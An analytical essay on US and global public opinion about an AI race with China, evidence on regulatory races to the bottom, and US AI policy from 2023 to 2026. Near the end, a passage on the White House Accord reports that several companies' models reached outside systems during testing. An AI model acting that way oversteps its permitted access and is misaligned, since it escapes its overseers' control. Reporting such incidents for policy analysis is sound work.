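Politicians who describe AI as a race presumably expect it to win people over. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments of this kind on Americans in a survey of 2,000 people, whose results appeared in 2019. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, all the participants in the experiment first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some of them then read one of three short news articles:

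- A senior official on the National Security Council called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning, but appealed to the good of all humanity.

Participants then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. Their answers to the two were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so people who wanted to cooperate were hardly less likely to want more military AI.

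The official's call to stay ahead of China made little difference. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. These results are weak evidence against the idea that talk of a race drives public opinion, because every group, including the one that saw no article, had read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of a further argument on people who had already heard about the race.

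A 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, comes closer to a direct test. It asked people whether they preferred limits on AI or policies that would let Americans develop it as quickly as possible, then asked again after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing it as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits. The rise may overstate the argument's effect in ordinary life, since people asked the same question twice with a warning in between can guess what the pollster is looking for. It could also understate the effect, since a single prompt is much less exposure to the argument than years of speeches.

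Outside the United States, the best evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

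- whether the aim was to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
- whether governments or technology companies would write the rules
- whether the rules would be national or international.

Because the features varied independently, the researchers could measure each one's effect. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, roughly four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), although it was significant without the adjustments that make the sample match the population.

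People in five of the seven countries surveyed preferred international rules to national ones. In the two leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this split with research on trade and the environment, in which people's views follow their country's competitive position. The split fits the idea that rivalry makes people wary of shared rules, but citizens of big countries might prefer their own laws anyway, and the survey never mentioned a race or a rival. People who prefer national rules don't necessarily want weak ones. Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those of any other country that "AI requires regulation", averaging 5.59 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.40 in the United States.

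### Wanting the lead and wanting rules

American polls on AI appear to contradict each other. Some find that the public wants to beat China, and others find that it would rather have strict rules. Much of the disagreement comes from what pollsters ask and how they add up the answers.

In spring 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, on a scale from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% gave a score of at least 6, and treats this as a "resounding yes" to the view that America must win. But only 37% gave a 10, and few people would take a 6 to mean "crucial". RAND funded the survey from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

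Pew, a non-partisan research centre that gets most of its money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, asked 3,488 adults a similar question in June 2026. In Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the United States to lead in developing AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it "not too" or "not at all" important. Pew's majority is as large as RAND's if the people who answered "somewhat" count as supporters, but without them there is no majority. Leading was extremely or very important to 56% of people aged 65 and over but only 26% of those under 30, and to 54% of Republicans but 34% of Democrats.

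Change Research, a commercial polling firm, asked what people would give up to stay ahead, which neither organisation did. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters the firm surveyed in April 2026 favoured stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead over China as a result. More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them. In the firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's AI, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive.

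Voters can want America to lead in AI and still support rules that might slow it down, just as most people want a higher income but won't take any job to get it. Many may also doubt that rules would make America lose its lead. Some rules, such as export bans, protect that lead. In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 Americans, reported by TIME, 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China.

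The share of people who choose caution still depends on how the pollster describes the two sides. The table compares the polls by the institute and America's New Majority Project with one from Gallup and one from Fox News, whose results Balara (2025) reported.

| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer such rules | 80% to 9% |
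| Fox News (Balara), December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, to manage potential risks | Advance rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| AI Policy Institute (TIME), June 2024 | Use America's lead to stop any country building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible, to gain a decisive advantage over China | 50% to 23% |
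| America's New Majority Project, 2024 | Put limits on AI development | Develop AI as quickly as possible (asked after the warning about China) | 50% to 33% |

The cautious option had more support every time, by margins of 17 to 71 points. The largest majorities came from questions where few people would oppose the cautious option, such as being careful or keeping their data secure. Gallup also asked about keeping rules, which sounds less drastic than introducing new ones. In another of the institute's 2024 questions, "taking a careful controlled approach" meant keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so the security argument favored caution. That option got 75% support among both Democrats and Republicans.

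Support for AI rules also depends on the alternative offered. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 78% chose mandatory safety standards for advanced AI over no regulation, but 66% chose them over a ban on more powerful AI. Some people who want a ban will settle for standards if a ban isn't available. Across eight wordings, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. The lowest figure was for national security tests of the most capable models, a proposal closer to an actual policy than most of those in the other polls.

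The institute is an advocacy group that favours slower AI development, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) covers a poll that deserves the same suspicion, because it was paid for by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups whose members' work AI threatens. But the sponsors' interests can't explain the whole pattern. Fox News has no obvious reason to want a result in favour of caution. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, the successor to Eric Schmidt's commission, which is not an opponent of racing. Yet its own poll found the largest majority for keeping the rules, including 79% of Republicans.

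These questions don't measure how much of the lead people would give up. "Even if it means developing AI more slowly" could mean a delay of a month or a decade, and respondents lose nothing by choosing the answer that sounds responsible.

### If voters want rules and governments cut them

These majorities make it less likely that a government cutting AI rules for the sake of the race is simply giving in to voters who are afraid of China. Officials may believe in the race themselves, or companies may have persuaded them. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than everyone else did. That difference might matter because most policymakers come from this group.

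Voters' views may also count for little because few of them base their vote on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania describes concern about AI as bipartisan and the public as waiting to see what politicians will do. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that majorities across the political spectrum told the centre the government had done too little. While the public waits, a party can ignore the issue, at least until its opponents take it up. The Human Artistry Campaign insists that AI already influences how people vote, but it has an interest in politicians believing this.

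There is some reason to think that support for AI rules would survive a Chinese breakthrough. In the Change Research poll of March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek's model had alarmed Washington, most voters still chose stricter rules. In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans thought China was already ahead in AI, and only 12% thought the United States was. If believing that America was behind were enough to turn people against rules, support for them should already be lower.

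According to Gallup, Americans' support for developing AI-enabled weapons depends on whether other countries develop them first. Players in a trust game reason the same way. News of a Chinese AI-enabled weapon could therefore shift American opinion quickly.

Public opinion leaves the American and Chinese governments largely free to join international AI agreements or stay out. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, neither American nor Chinese respondents preferred international rules to national ones, so a leader who refused to sign an agreement would not be defying a clear public demand. But respondents in all seven countries, taken together, gave even the less popular kinds of regulation an average score above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that a leader who signed would not face much resistance.

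## What regulatory competition did to taxes, labour and environmental rules

Governments competed for business long before they competed over AI. The French statesman Jacques Necker outlined the logic of a race to the bottom in 1788, as Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) note in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*. Economists now have decades of data on whether such races happened, and the findings differ for corporate taxes, labour rights and pollution rules.

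### Corporate tax

Corporate tax comes closest to a race to the bottom. The average rate set by law fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019, according to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2026). The OECD's figures for its members, which are mostly rich countries, show a larger fall, from 32.3% in 2000 to 24.1% in 2025.

The average corporate tax rate could have fallen because countries were competing or because the same economic ideas persuaded them all. Researchers therefore estimate how much one country's rate changes when its competitors' rates change. Heimberger (2021), in *Corporate tax competition*, pooled 604 such estimates from 33 studies and found that countries respond to each other, and found no consistent sign that journals had favoured positive results. But the estimates varied with researchers' choices, such as how much weight they gave to each competitor.

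After rates fell, corporate tax still raised an average of 3.5% of GDP in 2023. In low-income countries, it rose from 0.8% of GDP in 2000 to 3.1% in 2023. *The Economics and Empirics of Tax Competition* (Baskaran and Lopes da Fonseca, 2014), a survey of earlier research, concluded that competition had probably not reduced revenue much, though it noted some contrary evidence. Revenue might have risen further without competition.

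Governments can compete on tax by narrowing the tax base (the profits to which the rate applies) instead of cutting the headline rate. *The Hidden Role of Tax Base Reforms* (2025) estimates that changes in statutory rates lowered the average share of profits that companies in the EU pay in tax by 0.9 percentage points, and that changes to the base lowered it by another 0.6. Headline rates therefore don't reflect two-fifths of the estimated decline. Together, the changes cost governments €16 billion, or 3.5% of the tax collected from the companies in the sample. These estimates come from a simple regression, so they may include the effects of other causes. A government can similarly weaken an AI law by exempting more systems from it without changing its requirements.

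The fall in rates has since stopped, with the average at 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026. One possible reason is an agreement among more than 140 countries and territories on a minimum effective rate of 15%. Over 35 of them were applying it, or planning to, from 2024. According to the tax news site RegFollower, the OECD thinks that anticipation of the minimum may have helped to steady rates. If the agreement is the reason, it must have worked mostly through anticipation, because rates levelled off about four years before the minimum took effect. Even if the agreement worked, AI safety would be harder to protect with a minimum standard, because safety has no single published number like a tax rate.

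### Labour rights

Researchers disagree about whether competition between countries has lowered labour standards. In *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) compared 135 countries over 17 years and found that a country's standards tended to fall when standards fell in other countries. The link was clearer for enforcement than for the laws themselves, which suggests that governments hoping to attract investors often keep a law but enforce it less.

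Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi argue that rising standards can look like a race to the bottom in studies of this kind, because standards produce the same correlation whether they rise or fall together. They therefore looked only at countries whose competitors' standards had, on the whole, fallen over the previous year. They also measured competition more carefully, by how similar two countries' exports were and how much the competitor exported. Wang had earlier sorted exports into ten broad groups, one of which combined cork and wood products with iron and steel.

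With these changes, the evidence of a race disappeared. In 137 countries between 1985 and 2002, the estimated response to competitors' falling standards was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.025. In 144 countries between 1994 and 2010, it was −0.025, with a standard error of 0.060. A race to the bottom would produce a clearly positive estimate, and neither of these is distinguishable from zero, though the second is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

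Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also looked for regulatory chill indirectly. If fear of competitors holds a government back, that government should raise its standards once its competitors raise theirs. They found no sign of this either.

Both studies could be right. Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for investment, while Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied competition for export markets and warn that their result may not extend to investment. Investment is the closer parallel to AI, since governments compete to host data centres and laboratories.

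### Pollution rules

According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules drive dirty industries to places with lax ones. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed two decades of studies that compared firms or factories under different rules. Some of these studies rely on American law, which imposes much stricter rules on counties whose air fails federal standards. Because air quality depends heavily on wind and rain, similar factories can face different rules for reasons that have little to do with the local economy.

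The review *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* concludes that strict rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run and affect where companies put their plants. The harm is concentrated in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, and is small compared with general trends in production.

One likely reason is that most firms can comply cheaply. In 2005 American manufacturers spent an average of 0.4% of their turnover on pollution control, and even paper mills, steelworks and oil refineries spent only about 1%. The EU's carbon market was a heavier burden on the firms it covered, raising average material costs in power, cement and steel by an estimated 5% to 8%. Yet the OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* reports that the scheme cut emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012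 and had insignificant or positive effects on economic outcomes. Dechezleprêtre co-wrote the study behind that finding, so it is not an independent check on the review.

These results may understate the harm that rules do to firms. Surveys of compliance costs leave out firms that closed because of the rules. Governments may also exempt the exporters they are most afraid of losing, which would make the rules look harmless. And some costs fall mainly on newcomers. When the United States tightened its Clean Air Act in 1990, the running costs of cement plants did not change, but certification and testing added $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building a new one. Mandatory testing of AI models could similarly be a bigger obstacle for a new company than for an established one.

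### Can rules make firms more competitive?

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that strict environmental rules can more than pay for themselves, an idea now called the Porter hypothesis. Suppose a cleaner machine would also be cheaper to run, but each firm waits for another to try it first so that it can learn from the other's mistakes. A rule requiring every firm to switch would end the wait. A country that regulates early may also give its firms a head start in clean technology that other countries will later want to buy.

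In their review, Dechezleprêtre and Sato find that environmental rules lead to more innovation in clean technology, but that the benefits don't appear large enough to outweigh the regulated firms' costs. Abiri cites the review in arguing that AI rules need not slow innovation, and writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". The review supports the more modest conclusion that rules can redirect innovation, usually at a small net cost to the firms that must follow them. It is also uncertain whether AI safety rules would lead to innovations that firms could profit from. Research that makes a model more reliable could help a firm sell it, but testing whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon probably would not.

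### When strict rules spread

A large market can raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car emissions, which manufacturers had to meet to sell cars there. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi cite research on a similar effect in which better labour standards spread from importing countries to the countries that supply them.

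The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the European version the Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* credits Bradford with demonstrating it in competition policy, environmental standards, health and safety, data protection and online hate speech. It can happen when companies sell the product version they make for Europe everywhere, because that is simpler than making two, or when other governments copy the European law.

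Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected both to happen for parts of the EU's AI Act, which was then only a proposal. They reasoned that companies are most likely to sell one version worldwide when:

- the European market is too valuable to abandon
- European rules are stricter than other countries' and well enough written to follow
- customers will still buy a product that compliance has made slightly dearer or worse
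- making two versions is expensive, for example because compliance changes an AI system early in its development and the company must then maintain two systems side by side.

For these reasons, they thought the effect was particularly likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. All three fall into the Act's "high-risk" category, which covered an estimated 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market. They thought general-purpose models might be affected too, because developers may want products built on their models to meet European requirements by default.

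*The EU AI Act will have global impact*, from the American think tank Brookings, predicted only a limited Brussels effect, although some European policymakers considered a worldwide standard a critical goal of the law. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, whose article *AI regulation* (2025) treats rule-making as a game between governments and companies, think a Brussels effect is unlikely in the short to medium term. They point out that Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them, but that Apple and Meta delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. The difference may be that withholding an online service from one region costs a company much less than manufacturing two kinds of phone.

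A government doesn't necessarily back down when companies leave. Google and Meta left China rather than comply with its censorship laws, and China kept the laws. Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on their own rules for areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate only where the benefit is clear. In that case, Europe could keep strict rules without other countries adopting them.

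### How far AI resembles these cases

The theory of regulatory competition was first used to explain how towns attract residents through local policies. In its optimistic form, competition leads governments to discover the best rules, provided companies can compare rules and move cheaply, governments can change course quickly, and no country's choices harm the others. Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, doubts that AI meets these conditions. AI companies depend on large amounts of energy infrastructure, and immigration rules make it hard to move their staff. A government also has little reason to restrict AI whose harms fall only on foreigners, such as systems for cyberattacks, election interference or war.

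A race to the bottom should be weaker because companies find it hard to move, but stronger because governments are tempted to let harm fall on other countries. Smuha judged that the feared race had not yet fully developed, partly because governments and companies had come to see customers' trust as a commercial advantage. Smuha wrote before ChatGPT was released, when governments had much less reason to think that a few months' lead in AI might matter.

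A company can win weaker rules in a country without leaving it. Lancieri and colleagues argue that the French AI company Mistral partly succeeded in steering the EU's rules towards its own interests. They also say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of the EU's data protection law. If so, the Irish case fits Davies and Vadlamannati's finding that competition affected labour practices more than labour laws.

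Where a rule applies also matters. A company can escape a profit tax or a limit on factory emissions by moving production, but moving doesn't exempt it from product standards in the markets where it sells. Much of the EU's AI law applies to products sold there, so access to the European market gives the EU some power over American and Chinese developers. This power is weaker over dangers that arise while a company is training a model or using it internally, before there is a product to sell. It doesn't extend to military systems that governments build for themselves.

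Rivalry over security adds a pressure that studies of trade and investment don't capture. A country that loses a steelworks to its neighbour may still gain from trading with that neighbour, but a country that fears its neighbour's army cares about the gap in power between them. It may reject a rule that sets both sides back only a little if it expects to lose slightly more than its rival. Enmity has a similar effect in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But American AI companies are unlikely to move to China to escape safety rules, so the threat of relocation that drives tax competition is weak between the two main rivals. It is stronger between Europe and the United States. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that companies may read President Trump's January 2025 order on AI as an invitation to move operations to America.

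The case for deregulation also depends on how much rules slow AI companies down. Critics of European rules often cite the burden of compliance. In *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, Wooster (2026) reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, equivalent to 355 engineers working full time for a year. The figure comes from an industry factsheet, and the act is a competition law rather than an AI law. Meta had about 67,000 employees at the end of 2023, so the work would have occupied roughly 0.5 per cent of them.

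That is a small burden, much like the cost of pollution control for an average American manufacturer. But for a country worried about its lead, delays may matter more than cost. Baidu's chatbot was delayed in China, and launches were delayed in Europe, although companies that dislike a law have an incentive to blame it for delays.

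## Has rivalry with China weakened US rules?

Between 2023 and 2026 the US government adopted its first safety rules for frontier AI, repealed them, tried to stop the states from writing their own, and then began asking companies to show it new models before release. Officials cited China to justify many of these steps, but their explanations don't always fit the steps' timing or content.

### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

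President Biden signed his executive order on AI safety in October 2023. Its main binding rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any model then on the market had used. Developers of such models had to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests, but the models did not have to pass any test.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, in a document that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. He justified this by saying that Biden's administration had filled the government with "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices", without mentioning China or AI. He raised the rivalry three days later in a second order, which set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

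The repeal also fulfilled a pledge in the July 2024 Republican platform, which promised to repeal Biden's order because it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". That pledge came six months before the release of DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that David Sacks later cited in defence of the repeal. R1 came out on the same day that Trump repealed the order.

By July 2025, US policy put the AI race first. The AI Action Plan, published that month, opens by describing the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI", Transformer reports. Vice President Vance had already warned the Paris AI summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. The plan called for fewer regulatory barriers and discouraged state AI rules. But it also recommended research into how to control AI models, and government tests of frontier models for security risks, so the plan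 did not treat all safety work as a handicap.

Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. But one remark is thin evidence that American policy weakens Chinese rules.

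### The campaign against state laws

With no federal AI law, the states were writing most of the binding rules. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and the presidency, but seventeen Republican governors objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Congress again failed to block state regulation in November, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

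Trump then tried to do by executive order what Congress had refused to do. His order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". It states that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

The order's three specific complaints about state laws do not depend on rivalry with China. The first is that fifty sets of rules are hard for start-ups to follow. The second is that some laws, such as Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models. The third is that some laws reach beyond the borders of the state that passed them.

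A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on pressure:

- A Justice Department task force sues states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" laws, and states on the list lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
- Agencies consider withholding other grants from states that won't agree to leave such laws unenforced.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, explains when federal law overrides state rules on what AI models say.

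Trump also asked his staff to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI.

A year later, none of this had become a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The White House sent Congress a framework in March 2026. In July the FTC proposed a statement that federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

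Colorado is the clearest case of a state retreating. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over its 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure may have contributed, but Polis had voiced reservations when he signed the 2024 law, and the legislature had postponed it before Trump's order.

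Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, took effect in August 2026 with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A federal judge refused to suspend the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and the company has appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Allowing nudification seems unlikely to help the US compete with China.

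Proposals in Congress to override state laws now include federal safety duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a plan by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The pair's FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed that the federal law override only weaker state laws. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the odds of that version.

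Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft Senate bill that would override state AI laws but give companies a legal duty of care and let the government block dangerous models. Those last two measures would make federal rules stricter than they were under Biden's order, which included neither.

### The state laws that passed

The likeliest example of a state holding back from regulating AI because of competition with China is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models without considering how risky their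 uses were.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law. It has applied since January 2026 and requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act became milder too. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, about a week after Trump's order, in a deal that brought it closer to California's law. From January 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million.

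Illinois went further than either with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

Lobbying and negotiation made the first two laws weaker than their early drafts, and some of the lobbyists mentioned China. All three laws still added obligations for companies that had few before. They apply to the companies that are said to need freedom from rules to win the race, most of which are based in California. In June 2026, six months after Trump's order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasing their regulation of AI.

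### The federal turn after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. The research group Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the jump in its ability to exploit software flaws was real. By May the White House had drafted an order asking companies to share new models with the government before releasing them. Concern about systems like Mythos prompted the draft, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026).

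On 21 May, hours before the ceremony, Trump called off the executive order on AI. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he would do nothing to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). He also said the order "could have been a blocker", according to a fuller version of the remarks in Mitchell's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (2026).

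This is the most direct example of a president halting an AI safety measure because of China, and the halt lasted 12 days. On 2 June Trump signed an order nearly identical to the leaked draft (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The commerce secretary gained a role in consultations, and the period in which the government can examine a model before other trusted partners receive it fell from a maximum of 90 days to 30, though some people in the industry had wanted 14.

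The race may not explain the delay. *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that, according to some of its sources, several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. If that was the real reason, the rivalry was a better public explanation than a scheduling conflict.

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), attributes America's lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also says it gives the government no power to require a licence or approval for AI models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to a voluntary review framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its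 AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot see which models it covers. An ethics watchdog has sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

A voluntary review that nobody outside can inspect is a weak safeguard, but it is more than the administration had asked of frontier developers a year earlier. The change during that year was in an American model's ability to break into computers, not in China's own rules.

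A commentator in China's defence press saw the new safeguard as part of the rivalry. 王 (2026), in *美发布新版人工智能行政令* ("US issues new AI executive order"), described the 30-day limit as a compromise between innovation and security. But 王 also argued that Washington wants to export American safety standards through its choice of "trusted partners", and to build an AI version of the military-industrial complex. If officials in Beijing see American safety measures the same way, those measures may not encourage them to adopt their own.

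### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) It followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached outside systems during testing. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

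1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

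The accord creates no legal requirements, though its text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

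Biden had also begun with voluntary promises. Seven AI companies made safety commitments to his administration in July 2023, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group that September. He issued a binding order a month later. Illinois has already gone further than the accord in one respect, since its law will require outside audits.

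### Speed and restraint in the Pentagon

In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth states that slowness is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The strategy aims to put the newest commercial models into military use within 30 days of public release. It also created a board that can waive internal requirements not imposed by statute, and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. No civilian document of the period so openly accepts added risk for the sake of speed.

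The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Biden administration revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most new systems before the military develops or fields them. Because the directive is internal policy, a defence secretary can relax it without Congress, which makes it more vulnerable than a statute to arguments that the military needs to move faster.

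Efforts to limit civilian harm weakened for a different reason. In 2022 Biden's defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, adopted a plan to reduce civilian deaths. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that Hegseth was moving to close the offices that carried it out. He had long argued, including in a 2024 book, that lawyers and restrictive rules of engagement keep soldiers from winning. He based that argument on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, not on AI or China.

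The Pentagon's demand to use Anthropic's Claude models without restrictions led to a legal fight with the company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use the models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full court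 to rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

This dispute only partly fits the race argument. A general who expects to fight China may well see a supplier's conditions as a dangerous constraint. But shutting out one of the country's strongest AI developers seems unlikely to help the US win a race, and the government argued mostly about who controls the tools it buys. The disputed limits were also a company's terms of use, not public rules, so removing them would not be deregulation even if China were the only reason.

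### Rules that rivalry created

Fear of China has also produced some of the strictest technology rules in the United States. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits this by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026).

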